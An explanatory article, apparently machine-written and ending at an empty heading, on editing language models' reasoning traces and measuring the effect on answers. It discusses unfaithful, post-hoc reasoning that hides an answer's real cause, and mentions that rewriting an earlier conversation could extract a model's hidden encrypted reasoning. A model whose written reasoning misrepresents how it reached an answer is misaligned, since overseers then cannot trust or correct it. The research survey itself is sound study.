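# Effects of Expert Editing of Model Reasoning on Answer Quality

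## What it means to edit a model's reasoning

Expert editing of model reasoning means correcting a language model by changing its written reasoning. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. Many current models write intermediate steps before they answer. An expert with access to those steps, such as a lawyer, financial analyst or fact-checker, can delete, correct or add to them, and then have the model answer again. It is an open question whether the second answer is more often right or only looks better supported.

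The intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail, then draws on that work for its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace of this kind. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and complain that the traces are wordy and unstructured, which makes them tedious to check.

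Editing a model's reasoning trace can change its answer because the trace is part of the text the model uses to compute that answer. But an edit may have no effect, since a model sometimes writes down steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful.

A loan agreement makes the rest easier to follow. Lenders write covenants into such contracts, which are promises about the borrower's finances, and this covenant caps net debt at 3.5 times yearly earnings. An analyst gives a model the agreement and the accounts, with all amounts in millions, and asks whether the borrower complies. The model writes:

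1. Clause 14.2 caps net debt at 3.5 times earnings.
2. Net debt is 480.
3. Reported earnings are 120, after a one-off restructuring cost of 20.
4. Adding back the one-off cost gives earnings of 140.
5. 480 divided by 140 is 3.43.
6. 3.43 is below the cap of 3.5.

The borrower has breached the covenant, but the model's answer is that the borrower complies. This loan agreement doesn't allow one-off costs to be added back to earnings, although analysts often do this and many agreements permit it. Earnings are therefore 120, and the ratio is 4.0.

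### The expert's operations

The expert starts at the answer and works backwards. "Complies" depends on line 6, which depends on the ratio in line 5, which depends on the net debt in line 2 and the earnings in line 4. Line 2 matches the accounts, but line 4 does not match the contract, and no step in the trace cites the contract to support it. Line 4 is a load-bearing step, meaning a step whose removal or correction changes the final answer. Removing or correcting the clause number in line 1 would not change the answer.

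Searching a six-line trace takes a minute, but real traces are longer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. To make this search easier, Pang and colleagues built a prototype called Hippo, which uses a second model to sort the trace into a tree of topics. When the user points at a sentence of the response, Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that connect to it. These links only connect pieces of text, so to learn whether the answer depended on a step, someone has to change the step and run the model again.

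Once the expert has found line 4, they can prune it, which means deleting the step and usually the later steps that depend on it. Here, the expert would delete lines 4, 5 and 6. Lines 1 to 3 can stay, so the model does not have to produce them again. But pruning alone gives the model very little information. Nothing in the first three lines rules out the add-back, so a model that wrote line 4 once may well write it again.

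An expert who corrects the reasoning goes further and replaces line 4 with "The agreement forbids adding back one-off costs, so earnings are 120." Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) combine correction and pruning in *In-Place Feedback*. The user rewrites the faulty passage and deletes any later text that depends on it, and the model regenerates only the rest. They assume that the expert finds one or two mistakes in a response and changes nothing else. They used ordinary chat models that write out their steps in the visible response, so "reasoning" in their experiments means text the user can already see.

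Sometimes a trace goes wrong because it leaves something out. The trace above omits the agreement's definition of earnings, which the expert could insert as a premise before line 4. Or the expert could add general guidance, such as "use the agreement's own definitions, whatever the market custom." The premise settles this one point, while the guidance is vaguer but could also correct a second mistake that the expert has not noticed, provided the model follows it.

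In *CO-FACTCHECKER*, Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a system for checking public claims that uses much the same operations. The fact-checker comments on the trace in ordinary language rather than editing it directly, and an editor module sorts each comment into one of three kinds of edit: remove a step, modify a step, or guide the reasoning as a whole. The module makes the removals and modifications and condenses the guidance into a short passage at the end of the trace. This saves the expert some work, but the module can misinterpret a comment. Hippo instead lets users perform the operations themselves (add, edit, delete, regenerate), and it pauses to prompt the user when the model lacks some fact about their situation.

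Most of the large experiments in this field used language models instead of human experts. In their automatic tests, Sahnan and colleagues had a language model act as the fact-checker and gave it the published fact-check and a grading rubric. Choi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, make the edits. On most of their problems, it also wrote the feedback, after being given the correct answer and told not to reveal it. A model used this way is a simulated expert. It has the answer, while an analyst reading a new loan agreement does not.

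### How a correction reaches the model

The same correction can travel by three routes, and they leave the model with different text in front of it.

The most direct is continuation. The system gives the model the question and the edited trace, and the model carries on writing as if every word so far were its own. Sahnan and colleagues first strip out the old verdict and the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model resumes its working where the editor left off. They write the new trace as

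t* = t′ + g′ + (r₁*, r₂*, …)

where t′ is the edited trace, g′ is the guidance, and the r* terms are the steps that the model now adds. In the loan case t′ consists of lines 1 to 3 and the corrected line 4. The model goes on to write that 480 divided by 120 is 4.0, that 4.0 exceeds 3.5, and that the borrower is in breach. The edit has flipped the answer. The figure of 140 appears nowhere in the text from which the model was working. If the expert still objects to something, the cycle can start again; Sahnan and colleagues stopped it after three rounds in their automatic tests.

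A second method is to send the model the original question and the edited trace together as a new prompt, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Deep Interaction*. This works with any chat service because it only requires sending a message. But the model receives the corrected lines as part of a user's message and writes new reasoning in reply, which can depart from the corrections. In preliminary trials, Zhou and colleagues found that the model might repeat its earlier wrong ending if the new prompt was too similar to the old one.

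To fix this, they process the edited trace before sending it. Software compares the original and edited versions, puts the expert's changes in bold, and removes stock phrases and masks numbers in the unchanged text before them. It deletes everything after the edit except section headings. A separate model can then condense the result. In the loan example, the software would put the corrected line 4 in bold, mask the 480 and the 3.5 in the lines above it, and delete lines 5 and 6. The model would have to get the masked numbers from the question again, which is safe only if the question contains them.

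A new prompt also does not guarantee that the old error is gone. In one comparison, Choi and colleagues put the edited text into a new user message but kept the full conversation above it, so the model had both the faulty and the repaired versions.

Dialogue feedback is what most people already do. The analyst types, "This agreement does not let you add back one-off costs," and waits for a revised answer. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, the response at turn t is

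yₜ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, x the question, each y an earlier response and each f the feedback on it. Every faulty response is still in the list. Sahnan and colleagues rest a formal argument for deleting errors, as against discussing them, on exactly this difference.

Choi and colleagues describe three ways in which the conversation goes wrong, and the loan can supply a case of each:

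- The model damages something that was right. It accepts the point about earnings but now reports net debt as 460.
- The model passes over the feedback and divides by 140 again. Zhou and colleagues describe a particularly irritating version, in which the model concedes the mistake, apologises for it and then repeats it.
- The model takes in the correction and makes a fresh error further on, for instance by setting the new ratio of 4.0 against the wrong cap.

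Dialogue also spreads the model's reasoning across several traces, one per turn. Sahnan and colleagues found that users had to piece these together to see how the model had reached its verdict. But dialogue is easier for the expert, who can object to a conclusion without finding the line that produced it.

### Answers, reasoning and confidence

The edit that replaced line 4 and removed everything after it made a wrong answer right. Other edits to the same trace do less.

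Suppose the cap is in clause 14.1, and the expert changes "14.2" to "14.1" in line 1. The edit makes the trace more accurate, and a lawyer would want the citation fixed in any document sent outside the office. But the model still reaches 3.43 and reports compliance, even though the borrower is in breach.

Or suppose that the expert corrects line 4 to give earnings of 120 but leaves lines 5 and 6 alone. The trace now contradicts itself. The model continues after the words "3.43 is below the cap of 3.5" and reports compliance, as it did the first time. Another model might notice that 480 divided by 120 is not 3.43 and redo the calculation, but this one doesn't. This mistake is easy for an editor to make. According to Zhou and colleagues, a flawed trace typically starts correctly, goes wrong in the middle and then carries the error forward, and users who fix the middle may leave the later part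 unchanged because reviewing it takes effort.

Correctness of the answer matters most in the loan case, and two numbers describe how edits affect it. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after an edit, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Even an accurate edit can make a right answer wrong. If the model had also misread net debt as 500, it would have divided by 140 to get 3.57, which is above the cap, and correctly reported a breach because its two errors cancelled out. An expert who then corrected the debt to 480 but overlooked the add-back would bring the ratio down to 3.43, below the cap, and the answer would become wrong.

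Zhou and colleagues score the written reasoning as well as the final answer because they observed models reaching correct answers through incorrect steps. A problem counts as passed only if both are fully correct. A separate measure, the correction rate, tracks how often the step that the user targeted came out right. This rate can be high even when many final answers are wrong.

Editing can also change perceived justification, which is how well supported an answer seems to the person reading it. An analyst who sees the proper clause number at the top of the trace may feel surer of "complies", even though that answer is false. Pang and colleagues measured such perceptions in 16 participants, who compared Hippo with a plainer interface that also allowed editing. With Hippo, participants reported more control over the reasoning, more awareness of its assumptions and more confidence in their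 final decisions. The tasks involved uncertain trade-offs and had no answer key, so the results don't show whether participants made better decisions.

### What current systems show and accept

Continuing from an edited trace requires a service that shows the raw trace and accepts the edited version as the model's own text. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer this for their hosted reasoning models.

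Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 hide even that by default. The service and the developer exchange the full trace as an encrypted block. Developers who return the latest block must return it unaltered, and the service ignores any text they add to the empty field of a hidden block. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also reject prefilling, in which the user writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Earlier models accepted a prefilled reply with reasoning switched off, but even then users could not prefill the reasoning itself, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking tips*.

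The company has since extended the protection to the text around the trace. Under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request returns an error if the developer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before an encrypted block. This rule applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, but for Opus 5.5 and several other models it applies only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on another's output. A user could rewrite the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic accepts that such changes also have legitimate uses, and lets developers drop the affected blocks and continue.

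OpenAI's position is close to this. It does not show raw reasoning, provides a summary only on request, and passes earlier reasoning between turns in a form users cannot read. Starting with GPT-6.2, if a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, the service discards the reasoning that came after that part.

Google is less consistent in its wording. Its *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers Gemini 4 Argon, says that Agent Studio users can view the "full thinking process", but later says that the panel shows summarised steps. Google's *Gemini thinking* is clearer, stating that the programming interface outputs only the summary and passes the underlying thoughts as encrypted signatures. It advises users to study the summary when a response disappoints and use it to steer the model towards a better one, which in practice means writing a new prompt or a further message. The vendor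 EvoLink (2026) reports that Google's service rejects any request ending with a model turn for Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, and all later models. That would include Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available on October 13.

An expert who edits the summary these services provide is editing a paraphrase of the model's reasoning. If the analyst deletes the add-back from the summary and pastes the rest into a new prompt, the model receives a corrected account of its reasoning that still lacks whatever the summary left out. If the analyst instead types a correction into the same conversation, line 4 remains in the model's context, hidden from the analyst, because recent Claude models, and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on, keep the hidden reasoning from earlier turns by default. Both companies let developers leave out that earlier reasoning but not edit it.

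Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the model itself. Whoever runs the model controls all the text that goes in and can stop it, rewrite the trace and restart it from any point. OpenAI has released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who serve these models to return the raw trace by default, and notes that its own hosted models will not do so for the time being. Choi and colleagues ran their continuation experiments on open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Zhou and colleagues could use a hosted model because they needed only the new-prompt route. A law firm or bank that wants its experts to edit the actual trace has to run an open-weight model or pay someone to run it for them.

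## When an edit can change the answer, in theory

Correcting line 4 of the loan trace changed the answer because the model had worked out the ratio from that line. But a model computes its answer from both the question and the trace, so the question can also influence the answer directly. Suppose most loan agreements in the model's training data allow the add-back. The words "one-off restructuring cost" might then push the model towards "complies" almost regardless of the trace, and the six lines would be a write-up of an answer it was going to give anyway.

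Editing a reasoning trace can change the answer only if the model uses the trace to produce it. When the model gets its answer mostly from the question directly, the expert's edit changes the justification but not the answer.

### Two paths from question to answer

Statisticians separate such paths with causal mediation analysis, which *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies to language models. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the question, keep the original trace and check whether the answer changes. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the original question and substitute the trace from the changed question. Expert editing is like the indirect measurement because only the trace changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same distinction to measure how much of a planted hint's influence passes through a trace that never mentions the hint.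 An expert reading such a trace might find nothing to correct.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, distinguish four ways in which question, trace and answer can connect, building on a scheme from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024). Each has a different consequence for an editor:

- In a causal chain, the question shapes the trace, and the trace alone settles the answer. Correcting a load-bearing step should correct the answer.
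- With a common cause, the question produces both the trace and the answer. The trace explains a conclusion the model already held, so an edit only improves the explanation.
- In full connection, the question and the trace both influence the answer, and the result of an edit depends on which is stronger.
- In isolation, neither a misleading cue in the question nor a scrambled trace moves the answer. Fu and colleagues compare this to reciting a memorised answer.

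Most real cases are probably mixtures, because a model can draw on all the earlier text at every token. The mixture also varies by task. Random reasoning steps sharply reduced GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication but hardly affected its accuracy on addition.

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a justification is worse the more freely someone can change it without affecting the conclusion. They describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. An expert who corrected the 16 would improve the text but not the answer, which was already right.

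The same independence from the trace is more worrying when the answer is wrong. In *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a model doing simple addition sometimes responded to a planted error by inventing an unnecessary step that brought it back to the correct sum. A model strongly biased towards answering "complies" could do something similar with the loan. It might accept that earnings are 120 and the ratio is 4.0, then add that lenders usually tolerate a small excess and still report compliance.

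### Counting repairs and harms

The direct path puts a ceiling on the repair rate. If it alone determines 30% of a model's wrong answers, even perfect edits to the trace can repair no more than 70% of them. But a high repair rate doesn't guarantee a gain either, because edits also damage right answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the accounting formula:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × harm rate)

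This is exact for any set of questions scored both before and after the edit. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split accuracy in much the same way for models that correct themselves.

A model that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong has an accuracy of 60%. If experts edit every trace, and their edits correct 60% of the wrong answers but make 5% of the right ones wrong, the model gains 24 correct answers and loses 3. Its accuracy rises by 21 points, to 81%.

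The same experts could also edit the reasoning of a better model, one that is right 95% of the time. At the same two rates, they would repair 3 of the 5 wrong answers in every 100 and harm 4.75 of the 95 right ones, for a net loss of 1.75 points. To break even, their repair rate must equal their harm rate multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Reitich points out that this multiplier climbs steeply, from 3 when the model is right 75% of the time to 19 at 95%. With a harm rate of 5%, the experts would have to repair 95% of the better model's errors to break even.

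The repair rate may fall as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their own mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper. The study involved no experts and its models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that one model's repair rate applies to another.

The effect also depends on who supplies the reasoning. Reitich gave one small model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. An expert who knows less about a problem than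 the model does could, like Mistral, spoil more answers than they correct.

Many experiments avoid harm by using an answer key to revise only the wrong answers. The harm rate is then zero by construction, and the gain in the worked example becomes 24 points. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to review its own answers to common-sense questions. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when they used a key to leave correct answers unchanged. When the model had to judge for itself which answers to change, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. An expert working without a key also has to decide which answers need editing.

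### What a plain retry would have done

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so asking the same question again can turn a wrong answer into a right one with no help from anyone. Suppose that a plain retry repairs 25% of the wrong answers and harms 5% of the right ones:

| Per 100 questions | Expert edit | Plain retry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired (of 40) | 24 | 10 |
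| Right answers harmed (of 60) | 3 | 3 |
| Net gain in points | 21 | 7 |

Only 14 of the 21 points are due to the edit. A study that compares edited answers with the model's first attempts would attribute all 21 to the edit, overstating its effect by half.

The distortion grows if researchers test only questions the model has already got wrong. Some of those failures were bad luck and would disappear on a second attempt, even without editing. The researchers also can't detect harm from editing, because there are no right answers to spoil. In the example, editing would appear to repair 60% of the errors, but a retry alone would have repaired 25%.

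A retry control can even show that an apparent gain is a loss. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small models 378 short programming tasks and up to eight further attempts at each task they failed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% at the first attempt. When Verma showed it each failed program with the test results, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But it reached 74.9% when it received only the original task again, so seeing its own failed program had made it less likely to succeed.

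Other kinds of feedback do beat a retry. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into formal logic, and feedback on the specific error gave accuracy 9.6 to 26.5 points higher than a bare instruction to try again. This feedback may have helped more than a failed test because it indicated how to correct the error, while a failed test shows only that a program gave the wrong output. An expert who rewrites line 4 provides the same kind of information as the logic feedback. But a detailed account of past failures is not enough by itself. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three methods of carrying lessons from one attempt to the next in computer-control tasks, and none consistently beat a retry with no memory.

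For pruning, a closer control is to cut the trace at a random step. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used this control on a word-sorting task. Restarting from where the mistake actually was repaired 23.5% of wrong answers and made 11.1% of right ones wrong. Restarting from a random location repaired 11.8% and made 15.6% wrong. So about half of the repairs might have come from running the model again, and the rest from knowing where to cut.

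Researchers can also leave the model alone, since it may correct its own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents using websites and desktop software recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help. An expert who corrects the first mistake may therefore get credit for a repair the model was about to make.

Over repeated rounds, the advantage of editing over retrying would shrink from 14 points to 9 if each method's repair and harm rates stayed constant. Under that assumption, the formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has accuracy settling at the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and harm rates, which is 92% for editing and 83% for retrying. Constant rates are optimistic, since the easy errors are fixed first. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), improvement tended to level off within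 ten rounds even though the feedback drew on the correct answer.

### The case for deleting an error

An expert who has found line 4 could edit it or send a message about it. Sahnan and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of editing. They compare the two options by risk, the expected loss from the model's answer given the text in its context. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the chance of being wrong. The theorem concerns a faulty load-bearing passage, e, which is line 4 in the loan trace.

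They make two assumptions:

- **Symmetric bottleneck.** The model can take in only a limited amount of information, R bits, from the expert's feedback. The same limit applies to the module that turns feedback into edits, so editing gains no advantage from understanding the expert better.
- **Irreducible anchoring.** While e remains in the context and has any influence on the answer, risk cannot fall below L* + β. Here L* is the lowest risk achievable with any text that leaves e out, and β is a penalty greater than zero.

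The proof then takes only a few steps:

1. Dialogue can add text but never remove it. However many messages the expert sends, line 4 is still in the context.
2. By the anchoring assumption, every such context carries a risk of at least L* + β.
3. This is true of every possible message, so it is true of the best one.
4. An edit can delete line 4, so the best edited trace has a risk no higher than L*.

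The best edit therefore beats the best message by at least β. In symbols, with t the original trace, y the original answer, F the feedback and t′ an edited trace:

min L(t, y, F) ≥ L* + β > L* ≥ min L(t′)

The minimum on the left (strictly, the greatest lower bound, as is the one on the right) is over all possible messages, and the minimum on the right is over all reachable edits. R does not appear in the gap, so a longer or clearer message cannot close it. If L* were 10% and β were 8 points, no message could bring the chance of error below 18%.

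### How far the theorem reaches

This conclusion rests mostly on the anchoring assumption. If a context containing line 4 always carries a penalty, the conclusion follows from the fact that dialogue leaves line 4 in place. But the assumption applies only while the line still influences the answer. If the message "ignore line 4" removed that influence completely, the floor would disappear. Whether messages can do this would have to be tested, and the result may differ between models.

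Sahnan and colleagues suggest measuring a passage's influence by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. But Kang and colleagues found signs that altering a step can make a model reach its answer by a different internal route. If that happens, the test would not show how much the step mattered in the original reasoning.

There is good evidence that models carry over errors from their earlier replies in a conversation. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a second model to look for errors and habits carried over in this way, and it flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses. They then took the 96 cases that fell into the three most common types and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared if the model had been rerun with its earlier replies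 intact, because the cases were selected for having gone wrong, but chance is unlikely to explain all 96.

A closer test of the theorem gives the model the same correction with and without the faulty text. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) comes close to this, but it uses visible replies instead of hidden traces and a model instead of an expert. A separate model compared the earlier replies with what the user had asked for. The system then either added this analysis to the conversation or deleted the old replies and rebuilt the context from the analysis. With GPT-5-mini, deletion did better on code (57.9% against 52.6%) and database queries (48.0% against 32.0%), but worse on mathematics (75.0% against 80.0%). These were single runs on questions chosen for their difficulty. With gpt-5.4, the averages over four tasks were 77.2% for deletion and 77.0%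 for addition, and the two methods were also within 1.5 points of each other with two other recent models. Any penalty for leaving the old text in place was very small for these three models.

Other results suggest that β shrinks as models improve. Verma found that seeing a failed program lowered the weakest model's score by 13.8 points and the strongest's by 1.9, relative to a blind retry. Models of every size in the main family copied their earlier attempts about equally closely, but a stronger model's failed attempt was a better starting point. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from errors planted in its reasoning much better than the other models did. In Sahnan and colleagues' trial, the advantage of editing over dialogue on one dataset fell from 8 points with a 14-billion-parameter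 model to 2 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

The theorem also requires the old trace to stay in the conversation. If the developer drops it between turns, line 4 is no longer in the model's context when the analyst's message arrives, although the old answer, "complies", may still be.

Even with strong anchoring, the proof compares the best possible edit with the best possible message. It shows that a better trace exists, and leaves open whether an expert or an editing program will find it. To show how much editing can reach, Sahnan and colleagues count the traces available. For a trace of n tokens, a vocabulary of |Σ| tokens and up to k token edits, the number of reachable traces M satisfies

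log M ≥ k(log |Σ| + log(n/k))

This number is enormous, but most of those traces are useless, and the count doesn't tell us whether the best one is among them. An edit can still be better than every message without producing the best trace. In the earlier example, every message leaves at least an 18% chance of error, so a correction that leaves a 12% chance is better than any of them. But suppose the analyst only prunes lines 4 to 6, and the model often writes the add-back again. If that leaves a 30% chance of error, a good message might have worked better.

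Deletion can also remove information the model needs. *Agentic Context Management* includes a customer-service task in which the results of the model's lookups existed only in its own earlier messages. Deleting all of those messages cut the success rate to zero for every model tested, because each one kept repeating the lookups until it ran out of steps. An expert who cuts a long trace from too early a point can likewise delete correct figures along with the mistake.

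Another problem is that an editing program has to read the faulty text to fix it. When the model that extracted the user's requirements could also see the earlier replies, accuracy on the mathematics questions dropped from 80% to 40%, below the 60% achieved with no analysis. The editor module in Sahnan and colleagues' system reads the trace it is correcting. One participant in their trial reported that the module misread a comment and made the wrong edits, after which the reasoning went wrong and was hard to correct.

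## Experiments that alter the reasoning and watch the answer

Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the reasoning trace by altering the trace, usually with a script or a second model, and checking whether the answer changes. No lawyers, analysts or fact-checkers did the editing in the experiments below, and nearly all of the edits made the reasoning worse.

### Cutting, corrupting and blanking out

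In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these experiments. They cut traces short and had the model answer from what was left. They planted a mistake in a step and had the model write the remaining steps. They also replaced the whole trace with filler such as a row of dots, which left the model room to compute but no reasoning to read.

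In the loan agreement example, a researcher could stop the trace after line 3 and ask for the answer, change net debt in line 2 from 480 to 460 and let the model continue, or replace all six lines with dots. Later work shows that even if the model still answered "complies" every time, this would not be enough to conclude that correcting line 4 is a waste of the analyst's time.

How much answers depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. They depended on it most, by some margin, in AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). Lanham and colleagues suggested that the models could hardly do these tasks without writing out the steps. Across all tasks, though, reliance on the trace did not closely follow how much the written steps improved accuracy, so a model may do better when it reasons in writing even if its answers barely depend on what it wrote.

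The format of the reasoning also affects how often corrupting it changes the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models changed their answers much more often if they had first split the question into subquestions.

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests. *LIFT* (2025) gives a version of the truncation test that scores each step:

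score of step i = log p(answer | question, whole trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

If cutting the loan trace before line 4 lowers the probability of "complies" from 90% to 30%, the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the probability only falls to 88%, the score is about 0.02, and the question and the first three lines were almost enough to determine the answer. Cutting adds no foreign text, whereas a planted error may affect the model simply because it reads oddly. But the score can't isolate the effect of line 4, because the cut also removes lines 5 and 6.

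The filler test is also still in use. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaced each trace with a single "..." and counted the trace as faithful only if the answer changed.

### Answers formed before the reasoning

If a model has in effect chosen its answer before it starts to reason, an expert who edits the trace may be editing an explanation of that choice rather than the reasoning that led to it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began, then fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical formula, to predict the eventual answer from that activity. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two possible answers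 perfectly.

The probes scored above 0.98 when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge whether behaviour was socially acceptable. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. So the models seem to have reached some answers before writing anything and worked out others while writing.

Cox and colleagues then altered traces that had led to correct answers. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Traces containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer changed more. On the anachronism task, they flipped more than half of each model's answers, even though written reasoning did little to improve accuracy on that task overall.

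The early answer was therefore more like a default that the trace could override. This makes the filler test a poor guide for editors, because it measures whether the model needs a trace, while an expert wants to know whether the model will follow one.

Reasoning models show similar signs. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how such models decide whether to call an outside tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the first reasoning token. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace often rationalised the new decision, so an expert reading it would find an argument for a choice that the intervention had caused.

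Other experiments found no early decision. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that can act or abstain, probes placed a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. The score jumped to 0.976 only at the end, where a probe may be detecting what the model has just written.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested that worry in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it named a wrong candidate. The probe identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting the next word instead. The result did not hold for Qwen3-8B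 on general exam questions with a different kind of probe, where the final answer was much easier to identify than the next candidate.

A simpler test is to interrupt the model and ask for its answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this with Qwen 2.5-3B after each reasoning step on 200 school arithmetic problems. The model was right 1.5% of the time with no steps written, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished. It plainly had not worked out most of these answers in advance.

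Models seem to settle on an answer later in multi-step calculations than in quick judgements. The loan question requires calculating the ratio, but the add-back may be a quick judgement. None of these experiments used contracts or company accounts, so we can only guess which part would have more influence.

### The closing line

Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." Garcia found that this sentence accounts for much of what earlier experiments seemed to show about reasoning.

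Garcia began with a standard corruption test, giving Qwen 2.5-3B school arithmetic problems with worked solutions and putting errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. The natural interpretation is that the model's answer depends mostly on the late steps.

Garcia then removed the closing sentence, kept the rest of the reasoning and repeated the test. Errors in the last third now reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points instead of 76. The original test had mostly identified where the solution stated its answer. Garcia calls this a format confound because the layout of the solution produced a result that seemed to be about reasoning.

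A second experiment varied the reasoning and the closing line separately. The figures are the share of problems that each model answered correctly:

| Reasoning | Closing line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

An expert who corrects a middle step but leaves the old conclusion in place creates something like the third row, where the reasoning is right but the closing line is wrong. In that condition, both models got well over half the problems wrong. Correcting only line 4 of the loan trace is even worse, because line 5 also keeps the old ratio. It is safer to delete the old conclusion and every step that depended on the error before the model continues, as Choi and colleagues do.

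In the second row, the models were nearly always right when the closing line was correct, even though the reasoning above it was wrong. This could mislead anyone measuring the benefits of editing, because an editor who knows the answer could write it at the end of a bad trace and get a correct response. That would count as a repair, but the model would only be repeating the editor's answer.

The position of a wrong answer matters as well as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when Garcia put it at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when the same answer was in a header above the question. Qwen 2.5-3B also followed a wrong closing line after steps it had written itself, doing so 69% of the time, compared with 63% after steps written by someone else.

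Larger models were much less likely to be misled. In slightly different versions of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed 100% of the wrong closing lines, Qwen3-8B followed 73%, Qwen3-14B 48% and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. Garcia did not test any larger models. The strongest current open-weight models may well ignore a stale conclusion in school arithmetic, where they can redo the calculation. They would struggle more with a conclusion that rests on a contract definition missing from the text, because they could not recalculate it.

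The experiment was sensitive to the text that replaced the closing line. One placeholder, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", made Qwen 2.5-7B return 94 of 100 answers with the sign reversed. A more neutral sentence fixed most of this, but accuracy with intact reasoning still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. Garcia's main comparison for that model therefore uses only the 76 problems it could solve both with and without the closing line. The sign reversals also show that wording an editor thinks harmless can affect the answer.

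Early steps mattered more when the reasoning did not end with an answer the model could copy. Garcia wrote 60 problems with reasoning whose first steps defined the quantities and whose last steps did not state the answer. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, solved 80% of them with the reasoning intact, 70% with errors in the last third and 3% with errors in the first third. Once the old conclusion is removed, an expert's time is probably best spent correcting mistakes in the basic figures and definitions.

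### Models that undo an edit

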